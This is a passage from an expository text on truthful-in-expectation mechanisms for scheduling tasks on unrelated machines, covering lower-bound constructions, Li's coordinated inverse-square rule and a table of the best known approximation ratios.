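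*Tight Analysis* also shows that only groups of fewer than $n$ tasks can interact, but leaves these interactions in place. It replaces each task in the star with $L$ tasks of $1/L$ hours, and includes each small task with probability $\rho$. When $\rho$ is extremely small, an input almost never has more than one task, and the root's expected load divided by $\rho$ is about $(n+1)/2$. As $\rho$ increases, the best schedule can run the $n$ groups in parallel, and its expected makespan divided by $\rho$ drops from $n$ to nearly 1. This drop happens at a smaller $\rho$ when $L$ is larger.

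The root's load can't drop as quickly. Because interactions involve fewer than $n$ tasks, the load divided by $\rho$ is a polynomial in $\rho$ of degree at most $n-2$, and it always lies between 0 and $n$. With three machines, this polynomial is a straight line that equals 2 at $\rho = 0$ and cannot fall below 0 at $\rho = 1$, so it is at least 1.98 at $\rho = 0.01$. If $L$ is $10^8$, the optimum divided by $\rho$ is at most 1.003 at the same $\rho$, so the ratio is at least 1.97. Smaller $\rho$ and larger $L$ bring the ratio as close to 2 as we like.

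A mechanism's shares may jump when times change slightly, which complicates all three arguments. Anastasiadis and colleagues set the leaves' times just above 1, at a value where the root's utility doesn't jump. Li draws the star's times at random from narrow ranges. *Tight Analysis* averages the mechanism over slightly longer times, which adds a tiny error per task.

### The best possible factors

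For fractional mechanisms, the lower bound matches the inverse-square rule's ratio, so $(n+1)/2$ is the best ratio for every number of machines. For whole tasks, Lu and Yu gave a mechanism in 2008 that is truthful in expectation and has ratio $(n+5)/2$, which is 2 higher. Li closed the gap for seven or more machines.

Li uses the same probabilities as Lu and Yu, which are the inverse-square shares among machines within a factor of 2 of the fastest, but coordinates the draws differently. Suppose two tasks each take 1 hour on either of two machines. Independent coin tosses put both tasks on the same machine half the time, so the expected makespan is 1.5 hours. If the buyer instead gives each machine one task and tosses a single coin to decide which, each machine still has an even chance of getting each task, but the project always takes 1 hour. The owners' expected utilities are the same either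 way, so coordination doesn't affect their incentives.

For many tasks, the buyer lists each machine's possible tasks from longest to shortest and cuts the list into slots so that the probabilities in each slot add up to 1. Suppose a machine has a one-half chance of getting each of four tasks, of 3, 2, 2 and 1 hours. One slot holds the tasks of 3 and 2 hours, and the next holds those of 2 and 1. The buyer draws a random matching between tasks and slots, so the machine gets one task from each slot and its load is between 3 and 5 hours. With independent draws, its load could be anywhere from 0 to 8 hours. In general, a machine's load varies by no more than the length of its longest possible task.

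To bound the expected makespan, let $\theta_i$ be the probability that machine $i$ finishes last and let $r = \sqrt{\sum_i \theta_i^2}$. Li proves that the ratio is at most

$$\frac12 + \frac{n}{2}\,r + 2(1 - r^2).$$

If the same machine always finishes last, $r = 1$ and the bound is $(n+1)/2$. If the machine that finishes last varies, $r$ is smaller, and for $n \ge 8$ the middle term falls by at least as much as the last term rises. The case $n = 7$ needs a finer estimate. For $n = 4$, the expression reaches its maximum of 3 at $r = 1/2$, above the lower bound of 2.5.

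| Machines | Lower bound, truthful in expectation | Best known ratio | Best deterministic ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.506 | 1.506 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.281 | 5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 3.625 | 6 |
| 7 or more | $(n+1)/2$ | $(n+1)/2$ | $n$ |

With two machines, a buyer who can split tasks achieves a ratio of 1.5. If tasks must stay whole, the best ratio is slightly higher, about 1.505996. Inverse-square probabilities without a cut-off do not reach this ratio. Suppose A takes 1 hour on either machine, and B takes 1 hour on machine 2 and 4.24 hours on machine 1. Machine 1 then gets B about 5% of the time, and even if the random choices for the two tasks are coordinated as well as possible, the expected makespan is 1.62 hours, when 1 hour is possible. Li's optimal rule uses a different curve, found by solving a two-task problem exactly. The results for two and three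 machines also rely on exact computer calculations, which for three machines check 90,791 separate cases.

The lower bounds also hold for universally truthful mechanisms. With many machines, the best ratio known for these mechanisms is still $n/2 + o(n)$, which comes from using exponential draws. The upper and lower bounds therefore agree on the leading term, $n/2$, and a gap of order $\sqrt{n \log n}$ remains between them.
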